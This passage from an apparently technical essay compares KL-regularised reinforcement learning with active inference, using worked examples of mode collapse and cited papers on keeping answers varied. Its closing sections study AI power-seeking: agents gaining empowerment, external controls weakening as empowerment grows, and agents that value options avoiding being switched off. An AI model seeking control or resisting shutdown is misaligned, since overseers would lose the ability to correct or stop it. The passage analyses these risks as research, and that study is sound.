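The proof about G applies to an objective without the last term. For example, if each answer y is treated as an action whose only outcome is the answer itself, and the preferred distribution C is π* for λ = 0.1, then the G of y is −ln C(y).

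| Policy | Divergence from C | Average G |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in proportion to C | 0 | 0.81 |
| Always Rome | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Given the same preferred distribution, a model that minimises the divergence keeps recommending all three cities, while a model that minimises average G always recommends Rome.

Korbak and colleagues list active inference among the frameworks that "naturally avoid the distribution collapse problem", whereas Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues argue that the free energy principle leads to collapse. The apparent contradiction arises because the claims fit different versions of the theory. Korbak and colleagues are right about versions that compare the agent's whole distribution of behaviour with a target, because that comparison includes the policy's entropy, but not about agents that minimise expected G or planners that deliberately cancel this entropy.

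### Whether the penalty preserves diversity

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that, with a KL penalty, the best policy gives every answer a positive probability if the original model does, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. But that probability can be tiny, and with λ at 0.01, the model in the example recommends Paris about once in 11,000 answers.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that the penalised objective's target distribution is often narrow itself, because probability depends exponentially on reward. Rome's extra reward of 0.1 multiplies its odds against Paris by 2.7 when λ is 0.1, and by about 22,000 when λ is 0.01. Answers with the same reward keep the relative odds they had in the original model, so Paris remains 12 times as likely as Oslo whatever the value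 of λ.

Their remedy is to raise the reward for good answers that the original model seldom gives. Suppose the developer considers all three cities equally good and gives each a basic reward of 1. With λ at 0.1, adding 0.07 to the reward for Rome and 0.25 to the reward for Oslo gives each city a probability of one third. GX-Chen and colleagues report that this method made the output of language models and of a model that designs molecules more diverse without lowering its quality.

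When a program marks answers only as right or wrong, all right answers earn the same reward, so in theory a model can maximise reward while still varying among them. But *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves, for a simplified model with several good answers, that two common training algorithms settle on a single answer if they use no KL penalty and learn in small enough steps. This happens because an answer that by chance becomes more likely than the others tends to gain more from further training.

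In principle, a KL penalty breaks the tie in favour of variety. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, shows that as the penalty's weight λ approaches zero, the target distribution approaches the original model restricted to right answers, with their relative odds unchanged. A real network may not represent this target exactly, in which case there is a trade-off between variety and accuracy.

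In one of Dymetman's examples, the original model is correct half the time and gives three different correct answers. One candidate policy is correct 93 per cent of the time and keeps the three answers close to their original proportions. Another is correct 98 per cent of the time but gives the same answer 88 per cent of the time. The second policy scores better on the objective once λ falls below about 0.064. Dymetman suggests that this is why reasoning models often become more likely to solve a problem in one attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts.

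Raising λ isn't a simple solution. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) cites several studies in which training on human feedback substantially reduced diversity despite the penalty, and notes that a higher penalty keeps the model closer to the original model, whose outputs people like less. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy. The penalty works best when the original model is already capable, because it also discourages valid steps to which the original model assigns low probability.

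Researchers disagree about the main cause of the loss. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes it to the direction of the divergence. KL(π‖π*) mainly penalises a model for giving answers that are unlikely under the target, whereas KL(π*‖π) would penalise it for leaving out answers that the target includes. The second is hard to use because it requires samples from the target. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to the goal of maximising average reward, which the penalty opposes but does not replace. It proposes dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the model produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards.

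When the target is narrow, GX-Chen and colleagues give the better explanation. If the target recommends Rome almost every time, a model that matches it perfectly will too, whichever direction of the divergence is used. The direction matters when the network can't match the target, as in Dymetman's example. Including the policy's entropy in the objective therefore allows varied answers but doesn't guarantee them. *Forty Shades of Blue* (September 2026) still describes repetitive answers as a common result of this kind of training.

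### Whether a preferred distribution makes an agent milder

People worried about AI systems pursuing a goal too far may hope that a target distribution would restrain those systems. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a paper on AI alignment, gives this as one reason to use KL penalties, since developers seldom want a model to maximise its reward without limit.

The strength of the restraint depends on λ. At the optimum, training can't multiply the probability of any answer by more than exp(R/λ), where R is the difference between the highest and lowest rewards. Suppose R is 1 and the original model gives some harmful answer once in a million times. With λ at 1, the trained model gives it fewer than three times in a million, even if the reward mistakenly rates it the best answer. With λ at 0.1, it could give that answer about 2 per cent of the time.

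*Conditioning Predictive Models* adds that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the original. According to research it cites, the penalty lets a model earn more measured reward at a given distance, but no more of what people actually want.

An active inference agent that minimises expected G doesn't have this restraint. In a deterministic world it maximises a reward of ln C. Suppose an agent manages a stock of spare parts and C is highest at 100 parts. Both this agent and a reward maximiser with the same peak in its reward will aim for 100 and then stop buying. If C keeps rising with the size of the stock, both will keep buying. Any mild behaviour comes from the shape of the preferences, not from expressing them as a distribution. Nuijten and de Vries, for example, make C proportional to exp(r),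 where r is the reward.

In a noisy world, minimising G also favours uncertain outcomes, so the agent differs from one that maximises ln C. But preferring a door with a coin-flip outcome to a certain good outcome doesn't necessarily make an agent safer.

### Agents that keep their options open

A separate concern is that an agent may seek control over its surroundings. Wilson and colleagues measured this control, called empowerment, in their T-shaped maze, where the agent wants cheese and can't leave an arm after entering it. Empowerment was 0.69 at the start, because the agent couldn't yet distinguish the results of going left and right. It rose to 1.10 after the agent had seen the cue, and fell to zero in either arm. The agent's goal didn't include empowerment, but looking for information increased it.

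Wilson and colleagues conclude that external controls become less effective as an agent's empowerment grows, so people will have to govern highly empowered agents by influencing their preferences. The maze supports only the first step of this argument, that gathering information can give an agent more control, and doesn't test any method of governing an agent. The empowerment values also depend on how the modeller lists the possible observations. In a standard software version of the maze, with 24 observations, empowerment is already at its maximum before the agent sees the cue.

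The agent in the maze also gave up all its options as soon as it knew where the cheese was. Control was only a means to an end for this agent. With more time, an agent whose objective included empowerment for its own sake would have a reason to stay out of both arms.

Maximum occupancy agents value future options for their own sake, so they avoid death, which is modelled as a state with only one action available forever. This makes the principle attractive as a theory of animal behaviour. But if a developer modelled being switched off in the same way, a machine built on the principle would have the same reason to avoid it.

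A deterministic policy doesn't rule out the concern that an agent seeks options. The empowered agent in the four-room grid followed a fixed rule and still headed for places with many possible moves. By contrast, an agent that adds randomness one choice at a time may vary its actions without seeking options.
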